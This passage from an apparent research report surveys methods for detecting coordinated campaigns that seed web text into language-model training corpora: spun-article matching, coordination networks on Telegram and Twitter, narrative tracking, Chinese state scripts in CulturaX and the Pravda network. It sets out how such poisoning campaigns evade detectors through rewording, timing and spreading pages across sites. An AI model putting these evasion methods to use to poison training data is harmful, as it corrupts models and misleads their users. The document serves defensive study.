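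The team extracted the synonym dictionary from The Best Spinner, a popular spinning program. Spinning leaves words that aren't in the dictionary unchanged, and these made up about 6% of a page on average. DSpin compares two pages by the Jaccard similarity of these words alone and flags the pair if the similarity is at least 75%. To avoid comparing every pair, it lists the pages that contain each unchanged word and counts how many lists two pages share.

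The researchers tried this on spun versions of a 482-word article about mobile advertising. The table shows the average similarity between pages, first by four-word runs and then by unchanged words.

| Words the software tried to replace | Four-word runs | Unchanged words |
|---|---|---|
| One in four | 50.1% | 93.5% |
| One in three | 47.5% | 92.4% |
| Every other word | 30.5% | 94.6% |
| Every word | 23.2% | 80.2% |
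| Every word, never keeping the original | 24.9% | 74.9% |
| None (unrelated articles) | 20.1% | 27.8% |

When the software replaced as much as it could, four-word runs barely distinguished spun versions from unrelated articles, but the unchanged words still distinguished them. In a larger test with 600 spun articles, DSpin matched every one to its source. Both tests used the same dictionary for spinning and detection, which made the task easier. But the dictionary changed slowly, and 94% of its words were the same 138 days later.

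Pages with few unchanged words can match by accident, so DSpin also checks the words in the dictionary. It counts two words as matching if they are identical, are synonyms, or share a synonym, and requires an overlap of 70%.

The team then ran DSpin on pages from 797 wikis that spammers used heavily. Of 632,966 English pages with enough text, 32.4% were exact duplicates and 35.6% were spun. On GoArticles, a large directory of user-submitted articles, about 7% were spun. The researchers read two pages from each of 198 groups and found no unrelated pairs. With a sample this small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

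DSpin found small campaigns as well as large ones. On the wikis, 80% of the groups had nine pages or fewer, well below the 26 kettle pages that might survive FineWeb's filters. The links on the pages were further evidence of a common source, since in groups of at least 100 pages they led to only about 16 different sites per 100 pages. A campaign aimed at a language model doesn't need such links, so a corpus builder can't rely on finding them.

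### When a language model writes every version

A language model that rewrites whole documents uses no template and no fixed dictionary. Weiss tested an early version of this in October 2019 by training GPT-2, a small model by today's standards, on earlier public comments about Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He chose 1,001 of the model's comments from about twice as many, submitted them on a proposed change in Idaho, and then withdrew them. They made up 55.3% of all the comments received. When 108 people tried to tell the generated comments from the others, they were right 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing.

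The participants judged one comment at a time, so the study does not show whether clustering would have found the group. Some of the comments shared wording, and two of the published examples open with the same sentence about a waiver "which has problems as it is currently written". The comments also took different sides, so they were not a paraphrased campaign in the strict sense.

Machine-written comments may also differ as a group from people's comments in what they argue. *DOCKET* (2026) compared real comments on proposed federal rules with comments written by five language models. About 60% of the models' claims concerned procedure, compared with 16% of people's claims, and only 0.8% drew on personal experience, compared with 5.8%. But this signal is unreliable, since Weiss's model, which had been trained on real comments, readily invented sick relatives and lost jobs.

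The closest test of clustering on a reworded campaign comes from Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast posts to subscribers. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected about a million messages from 195 public channels covering the wars in Gaza and Iran. They added invented channels run by a language model. Each posted ten ordinary messages a day to look normal, plus either one or four that pushed a fictional story. Because the researchers had planted the campaigns, they knew which channels a detector should find.

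Each detector's score is how often it ranked a random campaign channel above a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Searching for identical text scored 1 when the channels copied each other and between 0.36 and 0.53 when each wrote its own version. A detector that counted shared words and word pairs still scored 0.86 to 0.93 on most reworded stories about an invented organisation, but 0.74 to 0.80 on vague stories without a distinctive name. Rewording tends to leave names in place because the message depends on them.

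A detector that compared embeddings worked much better. At four campaign posts a day, it scored 1.00 on every campaign, including those split evenly between Russian and English. At one post a day, with vague stories, it scored 0.94 or 0.87, depending on how the channels reworded them. In both of these cases, though, at most one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign.

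The way the detector scores channels explains the drop. For each pair of channels, it calculates

w = c / √(n₁ × n₂)

where c is the number of matching pairs of posts and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of posts by the two channels. A channel's score is the sum of its five highest values of w. Suppose each campaign post matches only its counterpart on each of the other channels. At four a day, two channels have 28 matches in a week among 98 posts each, so w is 0.29 and the score is about 1.4. At one a day, they have 7 matches among 77 posts, and the score falls to 0.45. A tenth of the real channels scored above 0.44 in a comparable week, often because they relayed the same news agencies.

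Lowering the threshold enough to catch 80% of the channels in one of these quiet campaigns also flagged 16.6% of the real channels. These false alarms included 30% of the channels devoted to alternative views of geopolitics but none of the eight Israeli channels. A corpus builder who removed everything above the threshold would therefore remove some political viewpoints more than others.

The same formula could score websites. If six sites had ten pages each and one page on each site praised the Brenlow, each site would score 0.5 (5 × 1/10). On forums with 10,000 pages each, the same matches would add almost nothing to the score. The formula is therefore better at finding small sites that exist mainly for a campaign than at finding planted posts on busy sites.

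Antonakaki and Ioannidis also planted campaigns in a simulated Telegram, where one language model wrote every channel's posts in response to the same headlines. The innocent channels resembled each other so closely that their median score was about 40 times higher than in the real data. The embedding detector scored only about 0.6, and catching 80% of the campaign channels meant flagging more than half of the innocent ones. This is an extreme case of the crowding that Kazdan and colleagues measured in machine-written text, since the real web is far more varied than this simulation.

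## Information operations on Twitter: detecting coordination from behaviour

On Telegram, comparing what channels wrote did not single out the quiet campaigns, and it flagged honest channels that relay the same news agencies. Accounts' behaviour can also reveal a campaign, for example when they share the same obscure links or use hashtags in the same order. Researchers can test such signals on data from Twitter, now called X, which released the posts of accounts it had suspended for taking part in state-linked influence campaigns. *Unmasking the Web of Deceit* (Luceri, Pantè and colleagues, 2023) counts more than 141 of these datasets, from 21 countries. Researchers can mix the released accounts with ordinary ones and see which a detector picks out.

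### From shared links to groups

Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, set out the standard method. It assumes that people who act independently rarely do the same unusual things. The researcher chooses a trait, such as the links an account shares, and gives each account a list of numbers, one for each link. Rare links get more weight:

weight = c × ln(N / n)

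Here c is the number of times the account shared the link, N is the number of accounts, and n is the number of accounts that shared the link. The similarity of two accounts is the cosine similarity of their lists. The program keeps only the strongest similarities as ties between accounts, and it treats any set of accounts connected by ties as a suspected group.

Suppose four accounts have shared some of three links, once each.

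| Account | Newspaper article | Petition | Obscure blog post |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | yes | no |
| D | yes | no | no |
| Weight of the link | ln(4/4) = 0 | ln(4/3) = 0.29 | ln(4/2) = 0.69 |

All four accounts shared the newspaper article, so its weight is 0, and D, which shared nothing else, is not similar to any other account. A and B both have the weights (0, 0.29, 0.69), so their similarity is 1. C has the weights (0, 0.29, 0), and its similarity to A or B is 0.38. Without weighting, it would have been 0.82. At a threshold of 0.5, only the link between A and B remains.

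Two accounts would also have a similarity of 1 if each had shared only one link and it was the same link. To avoid such chance matches, Pacheco and colleagues ignore accounts with little activity. When they looked for accounts that retweeted the same posts about the White Helmets, a volunteer organisation in Syria, they required at least ten retweets per account and kept only the strongest 0.5% of ties.

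The same steps work for other traits. For example, the team looked for accounts that used the same sequence of five or more hashtags in one day. They reasoned that a campaign might have a language model paraphrase its messages but would still use the same hashtags to reach the same audience. They did not test this conjecture on machine-written posts.

### Accuracy on the released archives

Luceri and colleagues took 9,663 campaign accounts from six sets of operations: China, Cuba, Egypt and the UAE, Iran, Russia, and Venezuela. They added about 159,000 ordinary accounts that had used the same hashtags in the same periods. Earlier studies had treated every account that still had a strong tie as coordinated. The team compared this with a ranking by eigenvector centrality, which is high for an account with ties to many other central accounts:

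xᵢ = (1/λ) × Σ xⱼ

The sum runs over all accounts j that have a tie to account i, and λ is a constant for the whole network. The scores below use the same scale as in the Telegram test, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect detector. The centrality scores are averages over the six sets. The last column shows the range across sets in how many campaign accounts had any tie in the network.

| Trait | Strong ties, earlier settings | Strong ties, tuned settings | Centrality | Campaign accounts in the network |
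|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same retweets | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 58–94% |
| Same links | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 44–94% |
| Same hashtag sequence | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 17–82% |
| Very fast retweets of the same users | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 11–71% |
| Similar text | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.80 | 32–90% |
| All five combined | – | – | 0.84 | 84–97% |

Similar text gained the most from the new ranking. An honest account may well have one close lookalike, but a campaign account resembles many others. This is encouraging for finding the kettle pages, since each has up to 299 counterparts, even if every match is weak. However, the archives end in 2020, before language models made rewording easy, so much of the similar text was probably copied.

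No single trait worked for every country. Shared links connected 94% of the Russian accounts but only 44% of the Cuban ones, while hashtag sequences connected 82% of the Cuban accounts and 17% of the Chinese ones. The combined network connects two accounts if they are connected in any of the five networks. Its average score is hardly better than that of shared links alone, and for Egypt and the UAE it did worse than hashtag sequences (0.70 against 0.84). But it spares a defender from having to guess beforehand which trait a campaign will show. The team also tried synchronised posting times, but dropped them because they did little to identify campaign accounts.

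Requiring a match on every trait is far too strict. *Multimodal Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Cresci and colleagues, 2025) applied five similar traits to tweets about the 2019 UK election. Of the 39,646 accounts tied to another account on at least one trait, only 257 had a tie that held on all five. In a Russian archive, only 6 of 6,921 did.

Accuracy improves with labelled examples. Luceri and colleagues trained a classifier on each account's position in the combined network, and 96% of the accounts it flagged were campaign accounts. When they pooled the data from all the countries, 95% of the flagged accounts were campaign accounts, and the classifier found 70% of the campaign accounts.

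These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The Chinese campaign accounts had about 2,700 tweets each, while the ordinary accounts in the same comparison had about 46, because the researchers had only a sample of the ordinary accounts' tweets. An account with more tweets has more chances to match others. About one account in 17 belonged to a campaign, a far higher share than one would expect among websites, and precision falls as that share falls. Twitter has never explained how it identified the campaign accounts. If it used shared links or similar text, the tests partly measure agreement with Twitter's own detector.

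### New campaigns and innocent groups

A corpus builder will mostly face campaigns that nobody has labelled. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) tested detection of such campaigns on ten state-linked campaigns and four ordinary communities: members of the US Congress, British MPs, academic security researchers and random users. Their classifier used measures of a whole community's activity over a week, such as the number of ties and the size of the largest connected group.

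The classifier's F1 score was 0.98 on new weeks from campaigns it had trained on, but 0.71 on campaigns and communities it had never seen. In the second case, it still caught 88% of campaign activity, but only 60% of its alarms were correct. That share fell to 28% when there were two campaigns for every 18 ordinary communities instead of five for every 15. The campaigns had little in common with each other, so training on some of them only partly prepared the classifier to detect others.

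Politicians caused some of the false alarms. Of the ten days that the classifier most often got wrong, one followed the 2019 State of the Union address, another followed the US president's declaration of a national emergency, and a third was linked to Remembrance Sunday in Britain. On each occasion, many members of one legislature retweeted the same posts and used the same hashtags. The other seven days had little activity and no obvious cause. Vargas and colleagues expect fans of a sports team to behave like the academics in their study, but did not test this.

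Activists can look even more like a campaign. The largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found through hashtag sequences, on a day in October 2018, had 404 accounts. All of them used Backfire Trump, an app that tweeted at the president on its users' behalf whenever someone died from gun violence. The detector correctly identified the accounts as coordinated, but the users may have been sincere. The team also warns that share buttons on news sites produce identical messages from people who don't know each other.

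Ordinary accounts can also form groups as closely connected as those in a campaign. In the Russian archive, Mannocci and colleagues found that most of the large groups consisted almost entirely of either campaign accounts or ordinary ones. The largest group that one algorithm found from shared links had 337 accounts, all ordinary. Some may have belonged to campaigns that Twitter missed, but the others presumably just had the same interests. The method separates communities well but doesn't identify which are campaigns, so someone has to read the posts to find out.

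The choice of detector also affects which communities get flagged. In the Telegram test by Antonakaki and Ioannidis, the embedding detector flagged no Israeli channels, even at its lowered threshold. But during the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, the detector that counted shared words flagged 62.5% of the Israeli channels and 56% of those that compile open-source intelligence, compared with 8% of Palestinian and Arab channels. A defender would need to check each community separately for errors.

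### When language models write the posts

The same experiment tested behavioural signals on posts written entirely by a language model. Matching shared links identified the invented campaigns perfectly when their posts carried a common link, but was useless otherwise. Matching posting times scored 0.95 to 0.97 when all the channels posted within five minutes, but only 0.42 to 0.54 when they spread their posts over six hours. Rewording has no direct effect on either signal. However, the signals appear only if the operator reuses links or posts at similar times, so their absence does not show that a group of accounts is uncoordinated.

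Some operators do repeat hashtag sequences. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) describes a network of accounts in which more than a third of the videos had synthetic voices. The researchers found the accounts through identical hashtag sequences, as Pacheco and colleagues had predicted for paraphrased text. The accounts also posted at the same times, and their usernames began with the same prefix. Another network had 68 accounts, and 98% of all possible pairs were linked. Since the search started from hashtag sequences, it can't show how many campaigns avoid repeating them.

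Campaigns also appear outside elections. *Crude, Commercial, and Self-Referential* (2026) examined 734,173 coordinated Chinese-language accounts on X that published 495 million posts between May 2024 and March 2026. The paper points out that researchers who expect coordination to follow political events will focus on elections and crises. They could then overlook the many accounts that promote something else, as the kettle campaign does.

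Machine writing has a recognisable style, at least for now. Antonakaki and Ioannidis trained a classifier on short runs of characters, and it distinguished the posts in their simulated Telegram from real posts by the same channels with a score of 0.96. Distinguishing real spring posts from real summer posts gave a score of 0.66, because the news had changed. But machine style is poor evidence of a campaign. *Machine-Made Media* (2023) reports that machine-written articles nearly doubled on the news sites it tracked over 2022 and 2023, and that many large, reliable outlets used them too.

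Shared reading can also make honest machine-written posts more alike. In *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence* (2026), agents that saw other agents' most-liked posts chose more similar words than agents that saw only the topic, though nobody had told them to coordinate. Bloggers whose writing tools draw on the same popular pages could produce the same pattern.

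A successful campaign adds to the problem by persuading others to repeat its story. In the simulated Telegram, Antonakaki and Ioannidis let some honest channels read the campaign's posts. In each of two runs, 15 honest channels then repeated the invented story in their own words, 46 times in one run and 31 in the other. The embedding detector wrongly flagged roughly 65 honest channels in each run, and 11 of those had repeated the story. If independent bloggers started recommending the Brenlow after reading the firm's pages, a search by meaning would group them with the firm. A corpus builder could remove both, but anyone who wants to name the people responsible would have to work out who published first and who only repeated the story.

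*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) argues that the influence of coordinated agents is visible only in the overall balance of opinion. A defender could watch for sudden shifts in that balance, but wars and product recalls also cause them.

### Following stories across websites

Retweets and hashtags are rare on websites, so researchers who follow stories across sites start with the text. *Specious Sites* (Hanley, Kumar and Durumeric, 2023) collected 1.9 million articles from 1,334 news sites that earlier studies had rated unreliable. Because one article often covers several stories, the researchers split the articles into passages of up to 100 words and embedded about 25 million of them. They then grouped the passages with DP-Means, a relative of k-means that starts a new cluster whenever a passage is too far from every existing cluster, so a defender doesn't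 need to know in advance how many stories there are.

The researchers also dropped clusters in which half or more of the passages came from one site, which removed author biographies and other standard text. They then dropped clusters with fewer than 25 articles. The 26 kettle pages that might survive FineWeb's filters would only just have met that minimum. This left 52,036 stories. In 30 randomly chosen clusters, 98.9% of the passages checked belonged to their cluster's story. Embedding took 10 hours on one graphics card, and clustering took about a day and a half.

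The team chose a cosine similarity of 0.60 as its threshold, and two experts judged that about 96% of sampled pairs at that level told the same story. In *CuraWeb*, most pairs at 0.91 were false matches. The two used different embedding models and also different standards for a match, since two passages can tell the same story without being duplicates. In the team's example, both passages are about the FBI's search of Donald Trump's estate at Mar-a-Lago, but one describes an investigation into classified records and the other a siege meant to terrorise a political rival. This threshold would therefore group praise for the Brenlow with complaints about it.

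*Tracking the Takes and Trajectories of English-Language News Narratives* (Hanley, Okabe and Durumeric, 2025) therefore added a model that classifies passages as for, against or neutral towards their subject. The study also included reliable outlets, for a total of 4,076 sites, 29 million articles and about 146,000 stories over 18 months.

They then used publication dates, which show the order in which sites covered each story, to look for relationships between the sites. An algorithm called NETINF searches for the network of influence that best explains these orders across all the stories, assuming that each site took a given story from exactly one other. If site B keeps publishing the same stories a day after site A, NETINF infers a connection from A to B. This method led them to a network of right-leaning sites that present themselves as local news outlets but all belong to one company,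 Metric Media.

A connection of this kind does not establish common control, because smaller outlets routinely follow large ones without taking orders from them. Hanley and colleagues found in the 2025 study that most of the stories other sites covered came from reliable and mixed-reliability sites, and that the Daily Mail's site was among the most common sources. Timing is stronger evidence when the wording is also close. *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation* (2020), as Pacheco and colleagues describe it, looked for similar text appearing within short periods to find networks of websites posing as independent news sources.

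Both website studies began with lists of known news sites. The kettle firm's recipe collection and gift guide would not be on such a list, so a corpus builder would have to run the search on every domain.

### From accounts to domains

To use these methods on a pretraining corpus, a defender has to find a counterpart for each signal, and extraction removes many of them.

| On Twitter | On the web | In a typical corpus |
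|---|---|---|
| Account | Domain | Kept in the web address |
| Similar usernames | Similar domain names | Kept in the web address |
| Similar posts | Similar passages | Kept, apart from what deduplication deletes |
| Retweet | Republished article | Deduplication deletes most copies |
| Posting time | Publication date or crawl date | Crawl date kept, publication date often lost |
| Hashtag sequence | A page's tags and categories | Usually lost |
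| Shared link | Outbound link | Usually lost with the HTML |
| Shared link | Common hosting | Discarded, since it is not part of the text |

A domain is a less precise unit than an account, because a blogging platform or forum has thousands of unrelated authors on one domain. The method therefore suits the firm's appliance blogs better than its forum posts.

Dates on the web are also much less precise than the timestamps on posts. Some of the Twitter and Telegram tests looked for posts within a minute or two of each other, whereas a crawl date shows only when the crawler visited. Publication dates are better, but in *Specious Sites* Hanley and colleagues had to extract them from the HTML with software and write their own code for sites where it failed. Publishers can also put any date they like on a page. A corpus builder could realistically notice that 80 sites started writing about kettles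 in the same week, but not in the same minute.

Links and shared servers should be weighted by how rare they are, as in the example with four accounts. Nearly every site links to Wikipedia or a large shop, so such a link should count for almost nothing, while a link to the only shop that sells the Brenlow should count for a lot. Large hosting companies put thousands of unrelated customers on one server, so sharing a server is strong evidence only if few other sites use it. A corpus builder who has discarded the HTML and the servers' network addresses can look up both for suspicious pages in Common Crawl's raw archive, but registration records have to come from elsewhere.

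The search should run before the quality filters, because comparing sites requires several pages from each. The firm spread 300 pages over 80 sites, or about four per site. If FineWeb's pipeline kept each page with probability 8.7%, only about three of the 80 sites would keep more than one kettle page. Most would have none, and the rest would have one, so they would look like sites that had mentioned a kettle once.

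## Chinese state-scripted articles in CulturaX: matching against a known source

A defender who has some of a campaign's text can search for copies without knowing dates, links or hosting. Waight, Yang and colleagues did this in *State media control influences large language models* (2026), using articles that the Chinese state had written or selected. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training corpus of 6.3 trillion tokens in 167 languages, and found matching text in 3.1 million documents. This text remained even though CulturaX's creators had combined several cleaned versions of Common Crawl and removed duplicates.

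The Chinese state coordinates these articles but writes them for human readers. The scripted articles date from 2012 to 2022, so nearly all predate ChatGPT, and Waight and colleagues believe that any influence on language models has been unintentional so far. The case therefore shows how well a defender can measure coordinated text in a corpus, but it provides little evidence about how well a defender could find someone who is trying to hide.

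### How researchers identified the scripts

The team's reference set consisted of 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo and 530,694 newspaper articles. Xuexi Qiangguo is an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought and shows its users officially approved content. The newspaper articles were based on central government scripts that newspapers have to print with at most light changes.

Four of the same researchers had identified the scripted articles for an earlier paper, *The decade-long growth of government-authored news media in China under Xi Jinping* (2025). A Stanford University research brief, SCCEI's *Speaking with One Voice*, describes their method. They searched more than 11 million articles from 46 newspapers for groups of similar articles that at least ten papers had printed on the same day. Ordinary shared material, such as weather reports and football coverage, rarely appears in that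 many papers at once. The researchers then checked the pattern against more than 1,000 leaked directives from the propaganda authorities.

The directives were direct evidence that the articles had a common source, as company records were for the net neutrality comments. Few corpus builders will have such documents, and even in this case the label on any single article is a prediction.

### Matching 189.5 million documents

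Chinese writing has no spaces between words, so software first had to split each document into words, as the team explains on its web page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* The program then listed every sequence of five consecutive words and compared the lists by cosine similarity, the measure introduced earlier for embeddings. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the formula becomes

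similarity = s / √(a × b)

Here a and b are the numbers of sequences in the two documents, and s is the number they share. Suppose a scripted article has 400 sequences, a web page has 1,600, and they share 160. The similarity is 160 / √(400 × 1,600) = 0.2, the lowest value the team counted as a match. The page contains 40% of the article's sequences, but these make up only 10% of the page.

The threshold has to be this low because a crawled page often contains advertisements and several unrelated items besides the copied text. Deduplication would almost never link such a pair. The two documents share 160 of 1,840 distinct sequences, or 8.7%, so at FineWeb's settings MinHash would have about a 1 in 22 million chance of matching them.

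Having a reference set also reduces the number of comparisons. After removing duplicates, the team had about 622,000 reference articles to compare with 189.5 million documents, or 1.2 × 10¹⁴ pairs. Comparing all the documents with each other would take about 150 times as many comparisons.

To choose the threshold, two research assistants read pairs of documents and judged whether one had copied from the other or both had copied from a third text. For pairs with a similarity between 0.2 and 0.3, one assistant saw copying in 85.6% and the other in 94.8%, so about 5% to 14% of these weakest matches may be accidental. Both assistants saw copying more often in pairs above 0.3.

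The assistants also checked whether the two documents were about the same thing. They most often answered that at least one document had no central subject, usually because the web page mixed several items. A search by meaning would therefore have to split such pages into passages, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with Olmo 3's data.

### Where the matching text was

The 3.1 million matches make up 1.64% of the Chinese documents. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, and was highest for plenums, the full meetings of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

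The differences between subjects are more informative than the overall 1.64%, part of which may come from stock phrases and accidental matches. They also matter more for a model's beliefs if, as suggested earlier, these depend on the state's share of the text about a subject. Almost a quarter of the CulturaX documents about party plenums contain text that matches the state's.

Waight and colleagues found 41 times as many matches to state text as pages from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because deduplication may have deleted Wikipedia's own pages and kept copies on other sites. They therefore also matched the text of 745,640 Wikipedia articles in the same way, and found matches in 0.13% of the documents, about a twelfth of the share that matched state text.

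Only 12.2% of the matched documents came from a government domain or one of 3,383 known Chinese news sites. The ten domains with the most matches included a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a site for reading novels. The team thinks some of the text came from outlets that have to carry the scripts, and that more of it came from the spread of standard official phrasing across the Chinese internet.

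A corpus builder who blocked these government and news sites would remove only about 12% of the matches and lose 7.64% of all the Chinese documents. The true share from official sites could be somewhat higher, since the team's list may be incomplete.

### What the matching misses

The method finds only text that shares wording with something the defender already has. The Brenlow sentences about descaling and toast would have a similarity of 0. A defender who obtained ten of the firm's 300 pages could find others that reused sentences from those ten, but would miss those that a language model had thoroughly reworded. State scripts suit the method unusually well because newspapers copy them closely, and SCCEI reports that verbatim reprinting increased over the decade.

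The 1.64% is therefore best read as a lower bound on how much of the corpus derives from state media, because it omits reworded articles and most of the state's other output. When the team compared a 5% sample of CulturaX with 7.2 million articles from Xinhua, the state news agency, and transcripts of the state broadcaster's evening news, it found a higher match rate than for the scripts.

A page can match because it quotes an official statement to criticise it, or because it lists the members of a committee, so the matches don't give a lower bound on the amount of harmful text. Deleting every match would remove almost a quarter of the documents that mention plenums, along with many plain facts. Neither searching the corpus nor deleting matches addresses censorship, which keeps critical articles off the web.

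### Adding scripted articles to a model's training

To test whether such text changes a model, Waight and colleagues gave extra pretraining to Llama 2 13B, an open Meta model that had seen very little Chinese. They trained three versions, each on a different kind of text:

- scripted newspaper articles
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
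- ordinary CulturaX documents of similar length, with a similarity of no more than 0.1 to any article in the reference set

Each version trained on 64,000 examples, and the team saved a copy after every 6,400. The team fine-tuned all the copies on the same mostly English instructions and asked them 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer was more favourable to China than the answer of a model without the extra pretraining. A score of 50% would mean no difference.

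The score was almost 80% after training on 6,400 scripted examples, which totaled no more than 3.3 million tokens because each was at most 512 tokens long. Training on all 64,000 scripted examples changed the model's answer to the question of whether China is an autocracy from yes to a claim that China is a democracy.

The other two versions also became more favourable, though less so. Some of the shift therefore comes from training on any Chinese text, and the scripts' effect is the difference between the versions. The most useful comparison is with other newspaper articles, because those also came from state-controlled papers and covered similar topics.

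The team got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B. Training on scripts also affected answers in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and to a lesser extent Korean, which share characters and therefore tokens with simplified Chinese. The effect was smaller when the team translated the fine-tuning instructions into Chinese. A commercial developer would normally include Chinese in fine-tuning, so the main result may overstate the effect its users would see.

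Placing the scripts at the end of pretraining instead of scattering them through it probably also inflated the effect, since *Hubble* found that models retain late text better. Waight and colleagues therefore present the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism. The experiment does not show how far the 1.64% in CulturaX would shift a model trained on the whole corpus.

### Signs in commercial models

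Outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models, so the team tested whether the models could recite state text. It selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the reference set and about as many typical of other CulturaX documents, then gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. The team counted a phrase as memorised if the number of single-character changes needed to turn the model's ending into the real one was less than 40% of the length of the longer ending.

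Five GPT and Claude models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, a rate at least as high as for the other phrases. The team checked whether a model might complete the state phrases simply because their endings were predictable. The state phrases were harder to guess, since 6.5% of their openings always had the same ending in a sample of CulturaX, compared with 44% of the ordinary openings.

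In a stricter test, the team took a random three-sentence passage from each of 6,499 scripts that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. Together, the five models reproduced 37 of the passages closely enough to count. This is good evidence that the models had trained on the text of some scripts, though that text could have come from any site that reprinted it. Like DFRLab's test with the RT article, this test would probably fail to detect a paraphrased campaign.

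The team also asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and English, then translated the answers so that the judges couldn't tell each answer's original language. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers. On questions about China, they chose the answer originally in Chinese as more favourable 75.3% of the time. On questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. The same tendency appeared when GPT-4o judged answers to real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

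Favourable answers in Chinese could also come from the attitudes of ordinary Chinese writers, or from how a company fine-tunes its models. The team therefore looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers. The less free a country's press was, the more favourable models' answers about it tended to be in its own language compared with English. This is a correlation, and the team concedes that none of its studies is decisive alone. Together, the studies make it likely that state media influences models' answers, but they don't measure how much of the slant it causes.

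Waight and colleagues repeated the memorisation test and both kinds of audit on newer models and found the same patterns. *Memorization Evidence*, a web page with some of these results, reports that newer and larger models complete more of the phrases. *Cross-National Audit* reports that the new country comparison included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. A panel of six models judged most of the answers, and four of them were also being tested. A panel is less likely than a single judge to favour one company's style, but its members may share a political slant.

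A developer could run this kind of audit to look for the effects of a campaign in one language. If a model recommended the Brenlow in German but not in English, the developer would know to search the German part of the corpus, although the audit would not identify the pages responsible.

### The greater exposure of smaller languages

State media make up a much larger share of the available text in some languages than in Chinese. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider et al., October 2026) released WorldStateMedia, a dataset of 118 million articles in 114 languages. Li, Haider and colleagues compiled a list of state outlets' web addresses and extracted every page from them in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. The total would be 58 million without pages repeated across crawls.

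The dataset's broad definition of state media includes both independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC, and outlets whose content a government controls. The table shows some of the languages with the highest shares.

| Language | Pages from state media | Share of those pages from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
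| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 6.4% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

The share was 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, because other pages far outnumber those of the state outlets. The Chinese figure is about an eighth of the 1.64% that text matching found in CulturaX. The two corpora and definitions differ, but counting domains would also give a lower figure if most state text reaches a corpus through other people's sites, because it misses those copies. The shares in the table may therefore be too low.

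A small campaign would also be much more prominent in a small language. WorldStateMedia includes languages with little more than 100,000 pages from all sources. In such a collection, 300 pages about the Brenlow would make up about 0.3% of the total, roughly the same share as all state media in the English crawls. This supports what Graf and colleagues expect, that languages with less text online are more exposed. Waight and colleagues likewise expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, repeats its key phrases, and uses a language that is rare in training data and spoken mainly in one country.

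A large or growing share does not by itself indicate a campaign. In the English crawls, controlled outlets accounted for 39% of state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Li and colleagues attribute the last steep rise, which began in late 2024, mainly to independent outlets blocking crawlers. The number of pages from controlled outlets changed far less. The percentages also depend on the outlet labels. The team applied its 2025 labels to every year, and with the 2022 labels the share rose from 33% to 82%.

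Li and colleagues did not train any models on the articles, so the shares measure only exposure. A filter that removed every controlled outlet would delete about 10% of the Uyghur pages, in a language with little text available, and would leave copies of the same articles on other sites.

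## The Pravda network and the TildeOpen filter: judging pages by their source

A corpus builder who knows which sites belong to a campaign can drop them without reading their pages. State media are fairly easy to list because most publish under their own names. The Pravda network instead runs sites that look like independent local news outlets, so someone had to link them to each other before anyone could block them. VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, made that link in February 2024.

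### How VIGINUM connected the sites

VIGINUM's *Portal Kombat* (2024) starts from one French-language site, Pravda-fr. Four other sites had similar names and were written in German, Polish, Spanish and English. Four of the five domains were registered on the same day in June 2023. All five sites had the same HTML structure, layout and outgoing links, and shared one server address in Russia.

Their design also resembled that of a group of sites for Russian speakers in Ukrainian cities such as Kherson and Mariupol. VIGINUM found 41 of these by searching for an unusual string in their source code. They had the same favicon (the small icon in a browser tab) as the five Pravda sites, and their server addresses were in the same narrow range. The agency then used the addresses to find 147 older portals named after Russian and Ukrainian places, the earliest from 2013. With the five Pravda sites,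 this made a total of 193.

Each trace alone would be weak evidence. The servers were on the network of Reg.ru, a hosting company with many unrelated customers, and two strangers can buy the same website template. But strangers are very unlikely to share all of a template, an icon, a set of links and a small block of server addresses. Researchers who look for coordinated Twitter accounts reason the same way.

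In the second part of its report, VIGINUM named TigerWeb, a web developer in Russian-occupied Crimea that archived copies of some older sites credited with "development and technical support". On one day in 2013, 25 domains were registered less than three minutes apart, and on another in 2018, 30 were registered within a few minutes, which pointed to automation. VIGINUM thinks TigerWeb may be working for a client but could not identify one.

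Of all this evidence, a typical corpus would preserve little besides the similar domain names.

The articles show that software copies posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and translates them where necessary. One French article translated the name of Catherine Colonna, then France's foreign minister, as "The Column". The five Pravda sites published 152,464 articles in under three months, or about 340 per site per day.

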